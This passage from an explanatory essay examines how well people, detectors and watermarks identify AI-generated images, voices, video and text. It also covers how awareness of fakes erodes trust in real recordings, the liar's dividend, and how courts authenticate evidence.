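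The same average helps compare other tests. Kim and Kim (2026) used pictures of faces in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used cloned voices in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, as did *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. *Can You Tell It's AI?* used voices reading scam scripts. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) used videos of landscapes, historical scenes and film clips in *Synthetic Realities*, and Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used videos of wars, disasters and other emergencies in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*

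| Material | Test | Published | People | Fakes spotted | Real items recognized | Average (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | Kim and Kim | March 2026 | 1,664 | – | – | 85% |
| Cloned voices | *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* | March 2025 | 300 | 61% | 67% | 64% |
| Cloned voices | Lavan and colleagues | September 2025 | 50 | 42% | 62% | 52% |
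| Scam-call voices | *Can You Tell It's AI?* | February 2026 | 22 | – | – | 38% |
| Mixed video | Sarfraz and colleagues | December 2025 | 87 | 57% | 64% | 60% |
| Crisis video | Liang and colleagues | August 2026 | 20 | 60% | 72% | 66% |
| Video of speakers | Shykula and colleagues | September 2026 | about 118 | 53% | 76% | 64% |
| Text | Diel and colleagues | 2024 | 15 pooled results | – | – | 52% |

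The crisis-video reviewers could also answer "uncertain", so chance is a little below 50 percent in that row.

The portrait test is the strongest evidence for the Photoshop argument. The fakes came from ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025, and participants noticed their skin texture and slightly painted look. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, report that participants did about equally well on real and fake faces, but that accuracy fell from 88 percent among people in their twenties to 66 percent among those in their sixties. The test shows that many people can learn the flaws of one generation of tools, but not that they will keep up when a new generator no longer makes skin look painted.

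Voices are harder to judge. Lavan and colleagues found that listeners took clones for human 58 percent of the time and real people 62 percent of the time, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, which may have removed useful clues. The low score for scam-call voices is less informative because all 16 clips came from two AI voices and two human speakers. In the larger test, 300 listeners did better with longer and unscripted clips, so keeping a suspicious caller talking may help a little.

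A mother who answers the phone also has to decide whether the voice is her daughter's. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) asked 1,290 listeners whether two recordings came from the same person. They said yes for 59 percent of pairs that combined a real voice with its clone, compared with 80 percent in Barrington's earlier test. But they said yes for only 69 percent of pairs in which both recordings were of the same real speaker, so they accepted the clones almost as often as the real voices. In about four-fifths of trials, the listener could not name the speaker, so the test doesn't measure how well a clone would fool a close relative.

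The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human 77 percent of the time after a five-minute text conversation.

Westling's forecast depends on people getting better with experience. Feedback, help from AI and similar measures raised accuracy to about 65 percent in the studies pooled by Diel and colleagues. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (2026), Stockner, Convertino and colleagues found 62 percent accuracy in experiments that tried to improve people's judgment of faces, and urged caution about what that means in practice. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not help them tell which voices were real. So training helps a little with some material, but even a trained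 viewer would be wrong about a third of the time.

These tests may overstate how well people spot fakes, because participants know they are looking for them. They may also understate it, because a silent five-second clip comes with no source to check, and Westling expected people to rely on the source.

### Detectors on unfamiliar fakes

Developers train most detection software on many real and fake items, and it learns which patterns separate them. A common score, the AUC, is the probability that the software rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. Random guessing scores 50 percent, and a perfect detector scores 100 percent.

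The weakness of this method is that the next fake may come from a generator the software wasn't trained on. Chandra and colleagues built a test called Deepfake-Eval-2024 from images, recordings and videos that had circulated online in 2024. The AUC of openly available detectors was 45 to 50 percent lower on this test than on older academic ones. The best commercial detectors did better, but not as well as expert analysts.

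The results for 2026 are no better. Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors, all trained on a collection of face manipulations from 2019. The detectors scored 76 to 94 percent on another set of manipulated faces, but only 44 to 70 percent on fully generated clips of speakers. Liang and colleagues found a similar drop with seven other detectors, which scored 68 to 99 percent on public tests but 44 to 57 percent on videos of crises. Researchers made the fakes in both tests, so these aren't samples of what people see online, but the public uses the same generators.

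Old training data explains part of the failure. When Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on clips from one newer generator, its score on xAI's video generator rose from 67 to 97 percent, although none of the training clips came from xAI's generator. The detector did not improve on Kling, a Chinese generator, and training it on clips from a different generator made it worse overall. Developers can retrain a detector to catch fakes from particular generators, but they can't be sure which others it will also catch. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) report the same problem with still images in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*. Retraining helped against the generators in the training data but carried over poorly to others, and fakes made with longer, more detailed prompts sometimes got past a retrained detector.

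Sharing a video also damages the evidence that it is fake. Liang and colleagues compressed their clips again, halved the resolution, cut the frame rate to eight a second and added an invented news badge. After these changes, the share of fakes caught by AI models that other researchers had adapted to detect fake video fell from 46 percent to 1.4 percent. Few videos go through all four changes, and eight frames a second is lower than most social networks allow. But compression alone reduced the share to 30 percent, and compression plus the badge reduced it to 14 percent, even though the badge changed nothing in the scene itself.

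General-purpose AI models have done much better on clean portraits. Kim and colleagues tested 19 of them on the same pictures they had shown to people. In June 2026 the best models only matched adults in their twenties and thirties. A month later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8 percent, compared with 88.5 percent for people in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 fakes but also labeled 22.7 percent of the real photographs as fake. Across all 19 models, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once when the researchers repeated the test, mostly with different example pictures.

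People and software also fail on different fakes. One generator in Shykula's test built its clips from a real opening frame. People called these clips fake about as often as they called real footage fake, but the clips were among the easiest for several detectors to catch. A newsroom may therefore do better using both people and software than either alone, but someone still has to find out which is right when they disagree.

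### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Tests usually contain about as many fakes as real items, while most uploads to a social network may be real. Suppose a network receives one million uploads and checks them with a detector that is right 95 percent of the time on both real and fake items.

| | If 1% are fake | If 30% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake uploads | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| Fakes it flags | 9,500 | 285,000 |
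| Real uploads it flags | 49,500 | 35,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 89% |
| Fakes that pass | 500 | 15,000 |

In the first case five out of six flags are wrong. The detector is no worse than in the second, but there are 99 real uploads for every fake, so even a small error rate on real uploads produces more flags than all the fakes together. In general,

share of flags that are right = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

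where *p* is the share of uploads that are fake, *h* is the share of fakes that the detector flags, and *f* is the share of real uploads that it flags by mistake. For nine out of ten flags to be right when 1 percent of uploads are fake, *f* would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

Tests rarely include enough real items to establish such a low false-alarm rate. In a trial run, GPT-5.6 Sol raised no false alarms when it was set to reason as long as possible. But the full portrait set has only 66 real photographs, and a model could get all 66 right even if its true error rate were about 5 percent. Claude Fable 5's false-alarm rate was far higher. If it performed as it did on the portraits on a million ordinary uploads, 1 percent of them fake, it would catch all 10,000 fakes but also flag about 225,000 real pictures, so only 4 percent of its flags would be right.

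A flag can still be a useful reason to look more closely. In the first case, the network's staff would have 59,000 uploads to check instead of a million. A second detector, also right 95 percent of the time, would cut the false flags to about 2,500 and raise the share of flags that are correct to 78 percent, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. But detectors trained on the same older examples are likely to make the same mistakes.

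Removing uploads or punishing users based on a detector's flag alone is much harder to justify. Unlike a spam filter, a detector that sees only one new picture can't use repeated messages or the sender's history.

### A picture on a golf course

In late 2026, pictures spread on social media that seemed to show Donald Trump kissing his assistant Natalie Harp on a golf course. Novak (2026), in *That’s Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, ran them through ZeroGPT, one of the first detectors to appear in a Google search. It rated the image "93% real". A second site, imagedetector.com, also rated it real with high confidence.

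A check for SynthID, an invisible watermark, then found that the picture came from OpenAI's tools. The generator adds this kind of watermark by spreading a pattern of tiny changes across an image as it makes it. Software built to detect the pattern can test for it directly instead of relying on how the picture looks, which is why the check could succeed where the two detectors had failed. The watermark was still readable after editing in Photoshop.

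The picture shows how a bad detector can make things worse. As Novak points out, people use such results to argue that a fake is real. But one picture isn't enough to measure how often the two detectors are wrong.

The watermark can also mislead people. Over Thanksgiving weekend, Ro Khanna, a congressman from California, posted a photograph that many people called fake because it carried a SynthID watermark. Khanna explained that he had used AI to hide some family photos visible in the scene. The watermark correctly showed that an AI tool had worked on the file, but not whether the tool had covered a few picture frames or invented the whole event.

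Novak therefore relied on other evidence as well. The woman doesn't look like Harp, the words on Trump's hat are garbled in the sharper versions, and no reliable source had reported anything of the kind. A careful picture editor would have made the same checks in 1995. But the checks probably took a journalist much longer than it took someone to make the fake.

### What a missing mark means

Provenance is a record of where a file came from and how it was changed, either attached to the file or hidden in it. The hidden kind is called a watermark. The main standard for the attached kind is C2PA, which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies developed. A camera or program that follows C2PA records what it did, computes a short digital fingerprint of the file, and signs both with a secret key. If someone later alters the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches.

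A signed record can hold much more information than a watermark. It could have shown that Khanna's picture began in a phone's camera and that an AI tool then changed one corner. But the signature proves only who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since. A camera will sign a photograph even if it shows a staged scene or a fake on a computer screen. The record is also easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't copy it and many websites strip it from uploads.

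A file without a mark may be an old photograph, a screenshot, or a fake from a generator that adds no marks. Anyone who runs an openly released model on their own computer can usually switch the marking off. Suppose 30 of 100 pictures are fake and 18 of the fakes carry a readable mark. Of the 82 pictures without one, 12 are still fake. An unmarked picture is therefore about half as likely to be fake as one picked at random from the 100, but a viewer who takes a missing mark as proof of authenticity will still be wrong about 15 percent of the time.

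Provenance works best for someone who wants to prove that a picture is genuine. A news photographer can keep the signed file and show it to an editor. Edited news photographs were manageable because there was an original to compare them with, and provenance partly restores that. It does not stop a stranger from sending an unsigned fake straight to its target.

### Europe's labelling law

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark the images, sound, video and text it produces in a way that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make deepfakes must tell the audience, with lighter rules for obvious art and satire. These duties took effect in August 2026. The duty to tell the audience doesn't cover purely personal use, so a teenager who fakes a picture of a classmate could be held liable only under some other law.

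To comply, Anthropic began watermarking the text its Claude models write. As Masnick explained in Techdirt, a language model picks each word partly at random, and the company can bias these choices very slightly in a pattern that only someone with the key can check.

In a simplified version of the watermark, a key marks half of the possible next words as "green" at every step, and the model picks green words 60 percent of the time instead of 50. A 25-word message would then have about 15 green words, a count that ordinary writing would reach by luck about one time in five. A 400-word essay would have about 240, which ordinary writing would reach about once in 30,000 times. The watermark is therefore unreliable for short messages but strong for long essays, unless someone rewrites enough of the text. It also works less well in computer code, where the model has fewer words to choose from.

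Masnick mainly objects that watermarking will hurt honest users. He uses AI to review and edit his articles but not to write them. A watermark shows only whether someone used AI at all, so people who are hostile to any use of AI can accuse a careful writer of cheating. The EU's code of practice does not ask companies to mark text that a model has merely translated or corrected, but Anthropic marks that too, since separating it from other text would be complicated. Anthropic also marks text worldwide, saying that it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to Europe. Masnick doubts this, because websites restrict features by country all the time.

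He has little sympathy for people upset that they can no longer pass off AI writing as their own, and he grants that marking would make some sense if deepfakes were a serious problem. The Khanna photograph supports his worry about false accusations, since many people treated a small edit as proof of a fake. The golf-course pictures are evidence against his position, because the mark exposed a fake that two detectors had missed.

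His objection is stronger for text than for pictures. Viewers can learn from a mark on a realistic photograph that the event may never have happened, which they often can't see for themselves. A mark on an essay doesn't show whether the essay is true. Marking text also offers little protection against fraud, because phishing emails are short and criminals can write them with small models on their own computers, as the researchers did in the German university experiment. The mark will appear on text that students and office workers produce with ordinary commercial chatbots, but a competent fraudster can avoid it.

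## Do fakes make people doubt real recordings?

A person who disbelieves every video will never fall for a deepfake, but she will also ignore real footage of a flood heading for her town. Defenders of the Photoshop argument say that awareness of fakes protects the public. To judge how much it helps, we have to count both the fakes people stop believing and the genuine recordings they start to doubt.

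When most recordings are genuine, a warning about fakes can cause more mistakes than it prevents. In an invented example, someone watches 1,000 videos, 100 of them fake, and believes 50 percent of the fakes and 80 percent of the real ones. A warning lowers those figures to 40 and 75 percent, so she believes 10 fewer fakes but rejects 45 more real videos. The two mistakes may not matter equally, since believing one fake investment advert can harm her more than doubting a dozen real news clips.

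In experiments reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow warned people about deepfakes and showed them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to think a real video was fake, and didn't help them tell fakes from real videos. Hoes and colleagues found something similar for written claims in 2024, in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones.

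Westling expected conspicuous fakes to educate viewers. Such education helps if viewers learn which recordings to doubt, but much less if they just doubt everything more. The people who called Ro Khanna's photograph a fake in November 2026 had learned that AI images carry watermarks, but not that a small edit can also leave a watermark.

### Recordings as a check on liars

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that this loss of trust is a greater danger than the fakes people believe. Rini, a philosopher, calls recordings a "backstop" for testimony, by which she means anything people learn because someone tells them. Her argument has four steps:

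1. Most knowledge comes from other people's word. Relying on it is reasonable because a speaker who lies or talks carelessly risks her reputation.
2. Recordings add to that risk. They can expose a lie afterwards, and people who know that a camera may be running have a reason to be careful beforehand.
3. Recordings can do this because they don't depend on anyone's word. Seeing an event in a video is more like witnessing it than like hearing about it.
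4. Once anyone can plausibly call a recording fake, viewers have to trust whoever made it. The recording becomes one more person's word, so it can no longer keep other people honest.

Richard Nixon denied for months that he knew about the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his office captured him ordering the CIA to interfere with the investigation. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter who had recorded him on her phone. He said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his because he only ever heard his own voice through his body, but he soon had to resign.

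Rini thinks recordings matter more for encouraging careful behaviour than for occasionally exposing a lie. She applies this mainly to public events, since few people expect to be recorded at home.

She also considers why Photoshop hasn't already made testimony collapse, given that people have known for decades that photographs can be faked. Part of her answer is that video and sound feel more real than still pictures, so losing trust in them would be more of a shock. She adds that a skeptic could always ask for a second recording of the same event, which a faker would have struggled to supply before generative AI made it much easier. This is a good reply to Westling, because comparing a picture with another source was one of the best defenses against doctored photographs.

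### How much a video tells its viewer

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, describes the damage in terms of probability. A video carries information about an event if the video is more likely to exist when the event happened than when it didn't. The greater the difference, the more information it carries. Cavedon-Taylor recounts Fallis's comparison with coral snakes, whose stripes signal that they are venomous. If harmless snakes with similar stripes become more common, the stripes are weaker evidence of venom, even on a real coral snake.

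Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a certain mayor has taken a bribe. If he has, the chance that a video of it comes out is 20 percent. If he hasn't, the chance that a convincing fake comes out is 0.1 percent. Once a video appears, the probability that he is guilty is

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 91%

If AI raises the chance of a convincing fake from 0.1 to 2 percent, the same calculation gives a 34 percent chance that the mayor is guilty. A sensible viewer of the same genuine video should now think the mayor is probably innocent.

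*Real Fakes*, another philosophical paper, adds that fakes can damage knowledge either by stopping people from believing something true or by weakening the support for a true belief they still hold. A viewer who believes a genuine video, but would also have believed an equally convincing fake, is right partly by luck.

In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis said that if deepfakes became cheap and easy to make, videos would prove no more than drawings. But how much a drawing proves depends on who drew it. An archaeologist's sketch of a pot, for example, is decent evidence of what the pot looks like.

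### Trust that rests on norms

Habgood-Coote rejects the third step of Rini's argument. He thinks recordings always depended on other people, and he uses the philosopher Sandy Goldberg's account of instruments to explain how. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it, though not on any particular person's word. In the same way, a viewer of a news video relies on the people who filmed, edited and published it, and on the rules they follow.

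He quotes Dominic Lopes, a philosopher of art, on why digital editing did not destroy trust in photographs. Editing was easy, but in the fields that use photographs as evidence, manipulation "is unprofessional, and is punished." This adds a mechanism to the Photoshop argument, and it fits the history of newsrooms better than Westling's explanation, which relies on an educated public.

On this view, a deceptive deepfake breaks rules that people were already breaking with false captions and slowed-down clips. People trust recordings less, but recordings remain the same kind of evidence. Habgood-Coote disagrees mainly with Rini, because he says Fallis also describes a change in degree rather than in kind.

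A loss of degree can still be very large, like the fall from 91 to 34 percent in the bribery example. Habgood-Coote may well be right that deepfakes are an old kind of problem, but the problem could now be too big for the old rules. He says he isn't arguing that deepfakes are harmless.

### What survives now that fakes are easy

In his 2023 paper, he gave another reason for calm: convincing deepfakes were hard to make. They required many images of the target, considerable computing power and familiarity with the software's quirks, and the best ones also used skilled impersonators. He pointed to a 2022 fake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in which the head sat off-center on the neck. He even suggested that shutting down forums and removing free software might make the necessary skills scarcer.

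People can now get a realistic video by typing a sentence, so this reason no longer holds. That also weakens his argument from history. He argues that anyone who calls deepfakes catastrophic for trust must distrust all recordings, because people have been faking them since the 1840s. But trust survived when fakes took skill and effort to make, which limited their number, so we can't infer that it would survive any number of them.

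His account of where trust comes from holds up much better. People can still ask who published a video and what that publisher stands to lose. But an anonymous maker has no job or reputation at stake, so nobody can punish him as editors punished Brian Walski. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) raises a similar objection about lawsuits. Most litigants aren't professional videographers, and a person who could lose his children or liberty has a strong reason to break the rules if he expects to get away with it.

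Norms can still work without binding the person who makes a video if they bind someone who passes it on to the audience. Diamantis and colleagues discuss a proposal like this by the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris, who suggests that people keep believing video from sources they trust and doubt the rest. They answer that this doesn't help the sources themselves. A broadcaster can trust its own crews, but it still has to judge clips that strangers send in.

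Trusting only established sources therefore disadvantages unknown witnesses. A 17-year-old passer-by filmed the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020, and people following this rule would have given her video little weight until an established source vouched for it.

Audiences can enforce some norms themselves. Habgood-Coote mentions a hashtag that two Black women, Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett, started in 2014 to expose Twitter accounts whose owners were pretending to be Black. Exposure can ruin a fake account's credibility, but its owner can open another the same day.

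### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage a guilty person gains by calling a genuine recording fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named it in 2019. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested it in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a response in which the politician falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can be sure what is true these days. In the other, the politician blamed opponents and urged supporters to rally round. The participants then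 said how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

Two of the experiments, nearly two years apart, compared written reports with video of the same scandals. The table shows the gain in support compared with saying nothing. The gain is in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists consider 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

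| Politician's claim | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can be sure what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | no clear gain | no clear gain |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | no clear gain | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, about 44 percent of people who read a written report opposed the politician if the politician stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 percent if the politician falsely called the report misinformation. The false claim mostly failed to reduce opposition when people saw video instead. Schiff and colleagues had expected a weaker effect for video, because people think it is harder to fake, but they had not expected the effect to disappear.

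The result for video is reassuring only if people still respond the same way. The last fieldwork took place before people could generate realistic video from a text prompt, and the excuse that a video was fake clearly helped only in the later experiment. By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 percent. Greater awareness may have made the excuse more believable, but the later experiment also took place just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling was high, and recruited participants through a different company, which may also explain the difference.

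Other details make the liar's dividend look smaller. Claiming misinformation worked better than apologizing or staying silent, but the researchers say only that it worked at least as well as a plain denial. If a plain denial works nearly as well, deepfakes have added little to what liars could already do. The researchers also cropped news logos out of the videos, which removed the clue that Habgood-Coote and Westling expect people to use. In a further experiment, a fact-check could erase the politician's gain.

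The false claims also did not generally lower trust in the media. This is evidence against Rini's prediction of a spreading collapse, but one survey is a poor test of a change she expected to build up over years.

In late 2018, President Ali Bongo of Gabon appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of public view for months. Opponents called it a deepfake, and the accusation contributed to a failed coup. The video was probably genuine, so public doubt harmed people who seem to have been telling the truth.

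In September 2025 a video showed someone throwing objects out of a White House window. Donald Trump said it was probably AI-generated, and added that if something really bad happened, he might have to just blame AI. Little was at stake, and the excuse failed because his press office had already indicated that the video was real. Such an excuse would be harder to disprove if the only other witness were the person making the accusation.

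### What courts do with recordings

Courts eventually have to decide which recordings to believe. In American federal courts, Rule 901 requires whoever offers a recording to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they claim. The standard is low, and the jury still decides how much weight the recording deserves.

Lawyers usually authenticate a recording in one of two ways. A witness who saw the event can testify that the recording shows it fairly, and the recording then officially only illustrates the testimony. If nobody saw the event, someone can explain why the recording system is reliable. For example, a bank employee might describe how a security camera works and who has handled the footage since the robbery.

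When photographs were new, judges disagreed about them much as Rini and Habgood-Coote disagree about video. In 1882 Georgia's supreme court admitted a photograph of a murdered man's throat, reasoning that no witness could be more impartial than the sun. A year earlier, New York's highest court had compared photographs to painted portraits, which could help a jury if other testimony supported them. So Fallis's comparison with a drawing isn't as alarming as it sounds, because courts have long known how to use drawings.

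Diamantis and colleagues ask whether this approach could work against "deepest fakes", which cost nothing to make and which nobody can tell from real recordings. They accept that a juror with only the video to go on should then doubt it. But jurors also hear where a recording came from, and lawyers can cross-examine the people who made it.

Diamantis and colleagues oppose excluding every recording that AI could have made. They give the example of a crash at an intersection, where a passer-by filming her dog doing a trick happened to catch a green light in the background. She testifies that she hasn't altered the video, and her phone still has the original. Someone could have generated the whole scene, but she has no reason to fake it and then lie under oath.

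The example is persuasive, but it is an easy case because the witness has nothing to gain. In a British custody dispute, a mother offered deepfake audio as evidence to make her former husband seem dangerous. Cross-examination is a weaker safeguard there, since people correctly distinguish lies from truth only about 54 percent of the time. The article acknowledges this and relies more on checking a story against other evidence.

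As of September 2024, its three authors had found no reported American decision that identified a deepfake among the evidence, but they warned that courts might be missing deepfakes. A year later, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake of a witness. The supposed witness had a flat voice and kept repeating her expressions, so the case doesn't show whether the judge would have caught a more convincing fake.

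Judges have been skeptical of people who call genuine evidence fake. In 2023 a Virginia appeals court noted that nothing in the case gave reason to doubt a video's truthfulness. In 2024 a New York appeals court upheld a decision to give videos great weight, despite the suggestion that they might be deepfakes, because there was clear evidence that they were reliable. Raising a vague doubt did not help the litigants in these cases, though it can help a politician.

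A proposed federal rule, 901(c), would make that practice explicit. Anyone who alleged an AI fake would first have to offer evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to convince the judge that the recording was more likely than not genuine, which is a higher bar than usual. In 2025 the committee that drafts the rules held this proposal in reserve and published a different one, Rule 707, for public comment. Rule 707 would hold openly machine-generated evidence, such as a computer's analysis of a crash, to the standards for expert witnesses, so it isn't aimed at hidden fakes.

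Rule 901(c) would discourage people from falsely claiming that real recordings are fake (the liar's dividend), but it could also hurt the victim of a very good fake. If the file contains no flaws, she needs other evidence, such as proof that she was somewhere else at the time. A poor defendant may not be able to afford an expert to examine the file.

Courts can also order people to hand over phones, question them under oath and take months to decide, while someone scrolling through a social network gives a video a few seconds. Diamantis and colleagues expect that ordinary viewers will also get better at judging recordings, but the experiments on warnings have produced little evidence of this so far.

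Their approach also reverses Rini's backstop, because testimony now has to support the recording. This works for the woman with the dog, whom everyone would have believed anyway. But the reporter who accused Fukuda needed a recording because it was her word against a senior official's. If people believe the recording only as far as they believe her, it protects her much less than it did in 2018. She could still produce the original phone, a record of the meeting and a colleague she had told that evening, but the official would only have to call the recording a deepfake.
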